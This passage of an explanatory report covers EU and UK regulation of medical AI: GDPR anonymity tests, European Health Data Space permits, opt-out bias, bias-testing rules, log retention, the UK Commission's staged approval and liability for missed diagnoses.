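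The GDPR's general principles then limit what the company may do. Purpose limitation is fairly permissive towards research, in the EU as in the UK. Data minimisation allows a developer to use 50,000 scans if the model needs them, but not to collect the patients' addresses just in case. Storage limitation allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them, although it may keep research data in that form for longer.

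### When a model counts as anonymous

If a trained model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. A company could then keep using it after deleting the training records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test for this in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The likelihood that someone could extract training data from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining personal data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

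According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the test for whether a model is anonymous includes asking whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls the test a high bar and says developers must be able to show evidence that they meet it. A model that reads a scan and returns one probability has a good chance of passing. A language model trained on doctors' notes is much riskier because it can repeat a patient's story word for word.

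The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants regulators to decide case by case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the board's opinion and expects national regulators to reach different answers. The criticism is fair, but a single numerical threshold would not suit both kinds of model well. The opinion also does not analyse the special rules for health data, which is a bigger gap for hospitals. It accepts legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing AI, but a company that trains on patient records still needs an exception to the ban on processing health data.

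### One application to train a cancer model

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327*, which creates the European Health Data Space, requires most organisations that hold health data to make them available for approved secondary uses. Very small companies and individual researchers are exempt. The permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", and both companies and universities may apply for access.

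A company that wants to train a model to find early lung cancer on CT scans starts with a public catalogue that describes each dataset, including its source and main characteristics. The company finds a suitable hospital network and a cancer registry, then applies to the country's health data access body, the public authority that will issue permits. If it needs data from several countries, it can submit one application, but each country makes its own decision.

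The company must explain the intended use, its expected benefit and the safeguards, and name everyone who will see the data. It must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate, so in practice it will have to defend each variable. The access body might decide as follows:

| Requested variable | Company's reason | Plausible decision |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans | The model's input | Yes, without names or patient numbers |
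| Diagnosis from the cancer registry | The correct answer for each scan | Yes, with days since the scan instead of a date |
| Age and sex | Checking accuracy in each group | Yes, with age in years instead of date of birth |
| Smoking history | A second input | Yes, if the model will use it |
| Scanner model | Checking whether accuracy depends on equipment | Yes |
| Postcode | It might improve predictions | No |
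| Psychiatric history | None | No |

Refusing the company's request for postcodes protects patients, but it also prevents the company from testing whether its model misses more cancers in poor areas. The company could have asked for a measure of local poverty instead and explained why the test needed it. Data minimisation is therefore easier for developers who plan their checks before they apply for data.

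The access body must supply anonymised data if they are sufficient for the company's purpose. They probably would not be sufficient here, because a series of detailed scans linked to a diagnosis may single someone out. The company would then receive pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party could hold the key.

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the hospitals then have three months to deliver the data, and the body has two more months to make the data available. The company could therefore wait eight months, or 14 if the body extends the first two deadlines as far as it can. The body may also set a longer period for the last step.

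The company's staff work with the records in a secure environment that logs what they do, and the company never receives a copy. They may download only non-personal data, and the access body checks it first. The regulation's article on secure environments has no specific rule for trained models, so whether the company can download its own model could depend on the EDPB's test. The company should test the model for memorised patient data before it invests heavily in training.

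If the researchers find something significant about a patient's health, such as a tumour that the original radiologist missed, they must tell the access body. The hospital then informs the patient or their doctor under national rules, unless the patient has asked not to know. The company must also publish its results in anonymous form, normally within 18 months of finishing.

A permit lasts for up to 10 years and can be extended once for up to 10 more. The access body must publish its permits and refusals, with reasons, which would have answered some of the questions about Foresight. The data in the secure environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. The body can keep the formula for rebuilding the dataset, but anyone later investigating the model's failures would probably need a new permit.

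Whatever the permit covers, it is illegal to use the data to set insurance premiums, decide whom to hire, refuse a loan, advertise or develop harmful products such as tobacco. A company that uses the data for any of these purposes, takes personal data out of the environment or tries to identify patients risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who is missing when patients opt out

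Patients will have the right to opt out of secondary use of their health data at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice later. But an opt-out does not affect existing permits, so someone who opts out a week after a company gets a 10-year permit may stay in its dataset for the whole period.

Researchers worry that opt-outs will make samples unrepresentative. Suppose a share *q* of a group opts out, and the model's sensitivity is *s*₁ for those who stay and *s*₂ for those who leave. A test on those who stay then overstates the sensitivity for the whole group by

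*q* × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

If 5% of patients opt out and the model finds 85% of cancers in those who stay but 70% in those who leave, testing only on those who stay overstates the detection rate by 0.75 percentage points. If 30% of a small minority group opt out, the same detection rates produce an error of 4.5 points for that group. A larger sample does not remove this error, because the same kinds of people are still missing.

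The best-known figures on how many people use such a right come from England, where about one person in 20 has registered a national opt-out. More than a million did so in one month of 2021, during a dispute over a plan to collect GP records. A national rate of 5% would do little harm to most models. Opt-outs would do more harm if distrust spread within one community, and the regular English statistics might not show this because they cover age, sex and place but not ethnicity or illness.

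In 2009, Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of medical records that asked patients for consent and found that about two-thirds agreed to take part. Those who agreed often differed from those who did not in age, sex, race, income or health, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. The studies required patients to opt in, which usually excludes far more people than letting them opt out.

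As a partial remedy, the regulation lets a country allow public bodies to use the records of people who have opted out for public health, regulation or important research, if they cannot get equivalent data another way. A regulator could then test a model on nearly everyone's records, even though the company had trained it on a smaller group. The test would be more reliable, but patients who had opted out might feel that their choice meant little.

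Privacy advocates think researchers already face too few requirements. "Development and innovation activities for products or services" is a broad purpose, and patients' consent is not required. The regulation does not require countries to let patients choose which purposes to allow. Someone willing to share data with a university studying cancer but not with a company may have to accept both or refuse both. This seems a defect, because a more specific choice would respect patients' wishes and might persuade some of them not to opt out.

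Researchers' complaint about delay is also reasonable. Scientists in Finland, which opened a similar national permit office in 2020, have complained about waiting times and the cost of secure environments. An eight-month wait is tolerable for a company building a new product but much too long for a hospital that suspects its model has started to miss cancers. Hospitals will therefore still need to run urgent checks on their own records under the GDPR.

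### Start dates and preparation

Nobody can apply for data through the new system yet. It will open in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set application forms and technical requirements |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits become available for most data, including patient records and cancer registries |
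| 26 March 2031 | The system adds genetic, clinical trial and socioeconomic data, among others |

The later date for socioeconomic data could delay some tests of whether models work equally well for poor patients.

The Commission is still writing the detailed rules. forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reports that the Commission asked for comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems. In November 2026 the Commission also took a step towards sharing records between countries, according to Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026). This step applies not to research but to patients' access to their own records and their care abroad, which the regulation also covers.

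### A hospital that holds no ethnicity data

Suppose a hospital network checks the finished lung cancer model on 1,000 patients with cancer. The model finds 810 of the 900 cancers in the majority group (90%) but only 70 of the 100 in a minority group (70%). The network does not record ethnicity, so it sees only the overall sensitivity of 88% and concludes that the model works well.

The network could use patients' neighbourhoods as a substitute for data on minority status. Suppose half of the minority patients live in one district, where they make up 50 of the 100 patients with cancer. Sensitivity would be 80% in that district and about 89% elsewhere. The 20-point gap between minority patients and others would appear as a 9-point gap between districts, and the network might attribute it to the district's older scanner.

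The original AI Act allowed only the providers of high-risk AI, normally the makers, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. DATUREX's *Recital 70* records that the Act treated this use as a matter of substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's exceptions. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, and to providers and users of other AI.

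The Commission had also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor recommended keeping the stricter wording, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators restored "strictly necessary".

The new Article 4a, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six conditions. For the hospital network they would probably mean the following:

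| Condition | Consequence for the network |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It must explain why neighbourhood is a poor substitute |
| Limits on re-use, and strong security | It replaces names with codes and bars other uses |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only a few named analysts see the data |
| No other party receives or sees the data | The maker gets the results but not the records |
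| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It may have to collect the data again to test a later version |
| A written record of why the use was strictly necessary | It documents the reason before the test |

These conditions make abuse less likely, but the ban on sharing is a serious obstacle for small hospitals. If a hospital has 12 minority patients with cancer and the model finds nine, the sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the hospital has learned almost nothing. If 20 such hospitals each counted their own results and shared only the totals, and the model found 180 of the 240 cancers, the interval would narrow to about 70% to 80%. The hospitals would need to be careful with very small counts, which could reveal who the patients were.

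The permission also does not provide the missing data. The network must ask patients for their ethnicity, and some will decline. National law may also limit collection of ethnic data, as it severely does in France. Article 4a itself does not require hospitals to test for bias. A hospital that does not want to find bias can still cite privacy as its reason for not testing, though the law now weakens that justification.

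### What a lawful log could contain

From August 2028 the AI Act will require high-risk medical AI to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace what it did. Hospitals must keep these logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the AI's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR requires hospitals to delete personal data they no longer need. The conflict between the two laws is limited because the GDPR sets no fixed period, so a hospital may keep a log for more than six months if it can justify doing so.

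Missed cancers often take more than six months to find. If the hospitals in LungIMPACT had deleted their logs after six months, they would have lost the AI's results for nearly half of the patients whose cancer both the AI and the radiologist missed, before anyone knew about the mistake.

Suppose a hospital compares the CT model's results with cancer diagnoses 18 months after each scan and allows six months to investigate the errors. It could reasonably keep this log:

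| Entry | Why the hospital needs it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the scan | To link the result to a later diagnosis | 24 months |
| The model's score and the area it marked | To see what the radiologist saw | 24 months |
| Whether the radiologist agreed | To measure how well human oversight works | 24 months |
| Date, software version and scanner model | To find out whether errors followed a change | 24 months, then monthly totals only |
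| Crashes and other faults, without patient details | To monitor the software's reliability | As long as the hospital uses the model |

The log doesn't need names, addresses or copies of scans, because the code links to the medical record, which the hospital keeps for the patient's care. After 24 months the hospital deletes the codes and individual results but keeps totals, such as the number of cancers found and missed each month. It can still use these totals to spot drift over several years, provided they are large enough not to identify anyone.

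The radiologists' decisions are personal data too. If a hospital uses them to rank its staff, radiologists may stop overriding the AI, so the hospital should use the log of these decisions only for safety checks. If the vendor stores the log on its own servers, the hospital's contract should also guarantee access to it, because the vendor could otherwise delete the evidence on its own schedule.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

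In November 2025 the Commission proposed making AI training easier under the GDPR, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. A new article would state that organisations may process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep a right to object.

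The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover some pseudonymised records. This could have mattered more to health care, because a company without the key to re-identify patients might have escaped the GDPR altogether. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the present definition and added standards for pseudonymisation.

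Under the training rule, a company would still need an exception to the ban on using health data before it could train on hospital records, because legitimate interest is only an ordinary legal basis. Campaigners' criticism of the rule therefore goes too far for these records. The privacy group noyb called the Council's position "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026), and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) notes that other campaigners described the rule as a blanket permission. The change would make it easier for the company in the lung cancer example to meet one condition of its permit, but the access body would still have to judge the others.

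The criticism is stronger when people discuss their health with a general chatbot or on social media, because no access body reviews how that data is used. A right to object helps them only if they know that a company is training a model on their words.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, Rudl reports, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two must then negotiate a common text.

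## The British plan for supervised approval and shared responsibility

In September 2026 an official commission proposed that new medical AI in the UK should be used under close supervision at first and earn full approval through its results in hospitals. It also proposed that makers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators share responsibility for safety. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but most of the detailed rules are still to come.

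The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to give independent advice. The Commission has no legal powers. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist, and his deputy is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. Their main criticism is that the present rules suit products that stay the same and that a regulator can assess once. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next.

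### What the Commission heard

The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses from patients, clinicians, companies, academics and regulators, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. About 65% wanted more monitoring of products after launch, and 61% thought the framework ineffective on data governance and privacy.

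People who answer an official consultation usually have a stake in the subject or a strong opinion, so these figures don't show what the public thinks. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a better guide, a series of workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Accuracy was the participants' top priority, and they regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

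These two wishes can conflict. In the pathology trial, doctors who reviewed a very accurate AI's output introduced many more errors than they corrected. Hughes says patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", but a hospital will still have to decide what to do when the AI is better at the task than the doctor reviewing it.

The Commission's practical proposals on oversight mostly concern support for clinicians. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) mentions better information about AI tools, stronger training and clearer responsibilities. A planned "readiness toolbox" would help hospitals judge whether they have the management and safety controls to use a product.

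### Learner plates for new models

Under the Commission's plan, a maker could introduce a new model early, under tight limits, at hospitals that had shown they were ready for it. The hospitals would help gather evidence, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation if the model proved safe and effective.

Suppose a company has a new model that identifies normal chest X-rays. In the learner stage, a radiologist could read every X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital could check a year later which patients had developed cancer. Unlike a test on old images, this would provide evidence about real patients before anyone relied on the model. The MHRA might then let the model clear some X-rays alone.

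However, the results may not apply to other hospitals. A hospital that is ready for AI probably has more staff to supervise it, so its radiologists may catch errors that radiologists at a busier hospital would miss.

A driving examiner also does not help the learner during the test, whereas a clinician supervising an AI can correct its errors before they reach patients. As in Utah's first phase, a good safety record under supervision therefore does not show that the AI can work alone. The MHRA should count the errors the AI made as well as those that reached patients.

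### Monitoring, updates and public records

The Commission wants AI devices to be monitored continuously while they are in use. Makers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting a decline. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report suspected problems with medicines and devices. The two kinds of report complement each other, because a doctor can report one missed cancer but is unlikely to notice that a model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%.

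Measuring such a fall requires linking the AI's results to later diagnoses. Hospitals could do this themselves and send the maker and the MHRA only the totals, but they would need enough staff and working computer systems. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI.

The Commission also says the present framework does not make it easy for makers to update their models when they need to. It wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does with change control plans. This could complicate the learner stage, because if a company retrains its model halfway through, some of the evidence will be about a version no longer in use. The MHRA will need to decide which changes are large enough to put a model back under supervision.

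Patients would be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. The number of incidents alone could mislead them, because a product with 5 reports from 20,000 scans has an incident rate more than 12 times as high as one with 40 reports from 2 million. A useful database would therefore also show how often hospitals use each product, though it would still miss errors that nobody had discovered.

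The Commission also recommends fining makers that break the law and reconsidering which products need review. Many makers register their AI as Class I, the lowest-risk class, on their own declaration, and the Commission thinks some of these products may need more scrutiny. Other software is outside device law altogether. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, this includes some note-writing tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review. Learner plates for medical devices would not cover such tools unless the definition of a device changed.

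### The timetable

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the government's first steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | The MHRA invites applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI devices and the rules for them |
| By December 2026 | The MHRA issues draft guidance on changes to AI devices |
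| 2027 | The MHRA consults on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |
| By spring 2027 | The government publishes a plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |

The government has accepted the recommendation on staged authorisation but has not committed to a way of carrying it out. It has promised only to explore new pathways.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

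A clinician who has the final say may be blamed for an error the AI caused. Critics call such a clinician a "liability sink". Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, says the Commission recognised this danger and observed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a chest X-ray for a cough. The AI marks it as normal, and a radiologist near the end of a long list agrees. Nine months later she learns she has lung cancer. Experts who review the first X-ray can see a faint shadow behind her heart. The hospital had recently replaced its scanner. The AI's maker had also found in its own tests that the model often missed tumours in that position.

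The radiologist, the hospital and the maker each had different duties:

| | Main duty | Strong case against them | Weak case against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Read the X-ray with reasonable skill | Most competent radiologists would have seen the shadow | Competent radiologists often miss such shadows |
| Hospital | Test and monitor the AI, and give staff time and training | It knew that misses had risen with the new scanner but did nothing | It checked the AI on the new scanner and found no change |
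| Maker | Test the model, disclose its limits and act on reports | It left the known weakness out of the instructions | It gave the hospital a clear warning |

More than one party can be at fault. If the maker warned the hospital but the hospital never told its radiologists, the hospital has a much weaker excuse than the radiologist.

English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the doctor in question did. With AI, the answer may depend on whether those doctors are assumed to have seen the software's result. Most radiologists might have spotted the shadow when reading alone but missed it after the AI had labelled the X-ray normal. If a court compares the doctor with radiologists reading alone, it expects doctors to resist automation bias, which experiments suggest many cannot do. Comparing the doctor with radiologists who saw the AI's result would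 excuse deferring to software that the hospital employs the doctor partly to check. A fair court would probably expect the doctor to examine the image independently, but would also consider whether the hospital had allowed enough time to do so.

NHS hospitals normally pay the damages when their employees are negligent, so the radiologist is unlikely to pay personally, and the hospital would have to seek any contribution from the maker. The radiologist could still face a complaint or an investigation by the professional regulator.

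The maker's liability is less certain. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent, but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. A new EU directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation to update British product liability law. It has an interest in moving blame away from doctors, but British law does leave the status of software unclear.

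The Commission recommends that a hospital's contract with a maker state which safety controls each party will provide, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also wants health departments across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress when their care falls below what they could reasonably expect.

That wording would not help every patient. If all the evidence fell in the table's last column, everyone would have acted reasonably, and the woman might get nothing for her missed cancer. No AI finds every tumour, so some patients will be in her position however well people supervise the AI. A no-fault scheme could compensate her, as New Zealand's does for many treatment injuries, but the public would have to pay for it, and makers might have less reason to prevent errors.

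A patient who proves negligence can still lose, because English law normally requires her to show that she would probably have avoided the harm without the negligence. In *Gregg v Scott* in 2005, a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim because his chance had been below 50% even before the delay.

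The woman would also need evidence of the output the AI gave the radiologist and which version the hospital was using. If the hospital or the maker had deleted the log, she might be unable to show whether the AI contributed to the error. The cheapest defendant to sue would then be the radiologist named on the report.

In its summary of the Commission's research, the UK government calls uncertainty about liability "a significant barrier" to adopting AI safely and says that separate work on liability is under way.

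### The American Medical Association's answer

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published its own framework. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, and that the AMA argues all of them must be accountable to protect patients. This is close to the Commission's position, although the AMA represents doctors and the Commission advises a regulator.

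The Commission and the AMA differ most clearly on contracts. The Commission hopes contracts will divide the work of keeping patients safe. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA worries about contracts that shift the cost of a mistake. The AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses.

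Suppose a US court awards a patient $1 million and finds the AI's maker 60% responsible, the hospital 30% and the doctor 10%. The maker would normally pay $600,000. If the hospital had promised to indemnify the maker, it would pay both their shares, a total of $900,000. The maker would then have less reason to fix the fault, and the hospital cannot fix it because it does not control the model.

Indemnities are sometimes reasonable. If a hospital uses an adult model on children against the maker's instructions, it should pay for the resulting errors. It should not have to pay for the maker's own mistakes, but a small hospital may have to accept a clause requiring this to get the product. British contracts could contain such clauses too, so listing each party's duties will not protect the NHS unless the contract also makes each party pay for its own failures.

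Experts at a meeting reported by Harvard Medical School proposed a similar compromise. They thought clinicians should remain legally responsible for their decisions, but AI companies should accept part of the liability once health systems widely adopt their tools. The maker of IDx-DR has gone further by accepting liability for its device's errors. This is easier for a company whose device makes the diagnosis alone than for one whose product shares the work with a doctor.

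### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

US juries often decide malpractice cases, so doctors have reason to care how ordinary people view a decision to follow or override an AI. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of the doctor.

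In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues studied a missed diagnosis. They asked US adults whether a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed had failed in the duty of care:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist rejected its finding | 73% |

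The radiologist made the same mistake in all three versions, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had disagreed. The AI's agreement helped the radiologist only a little. The share of participants who faulted the radiologist fell from 73% to 49% when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Lawyers defending a doctor will therefore want the product's error rates, so doctors have another reason to ask hospitals and makers for them.

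These were short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see the scans and discuss the verdict with each other. The results still suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to follow an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. This would probably lead to more unnecessary scans. A doctor who rejects a warning can reduce the legal risk by recording why, although that takes time.

The experiments apply less to Britain, where judges decide almost all medical negligence cases without a jury. A judge may understand false alarm rates better than a juror, but may still be influenced by hindsight.

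### Whether doctors keep checking after launch

Most plans for clinical AI describe how doctors will supervise it at the start, but much less is known about whether they still do so a year later. Chang and colleagues surveyed US hospitals on whether they evaluated their models after launch, but a hospital can monitor a model closely without measuring how well its doctors catch errors.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians and companies, recommend testing each model on local patients and monitoring it for drift or bias. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says these recommendations leave many details to the organisations that use the AI, and that it is unclear in the United States who must pay when things go wrong.

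A hospital could start by tracking how often doctors override the AI. Suppose radiologists read 5,000 X-rays in January and override the AI on 300 (6%). In June they read another 5,000 but override it on 50 (1%), although the maker has not updated the software. They may have learned not to override the AI when it is right, or they may have stopped looking carefully at the X-rays.

To find out, the hospital could take 500 X-rays from each month on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed, and ask a second radiologist to reread them without seeing either answer. If the second radiologist finds 5 errors in the January sample and 20 in the June sample, the error rate among these X-rays has risen from 1% to 4%. Across the whole month, that is about 150 more uncorrected errors in June than in January.

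Rereading 500 X-rays adds about 10% to the month's reading work. The hospital could do it twice a year, or more often after a software update.

Such checks would fit the next phase of AI Airlock, which will focus on surveillance after launch, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). If the MHRA tests only whether the software remains accurate, it could miss a decline in the human checking that justified the software's approval.
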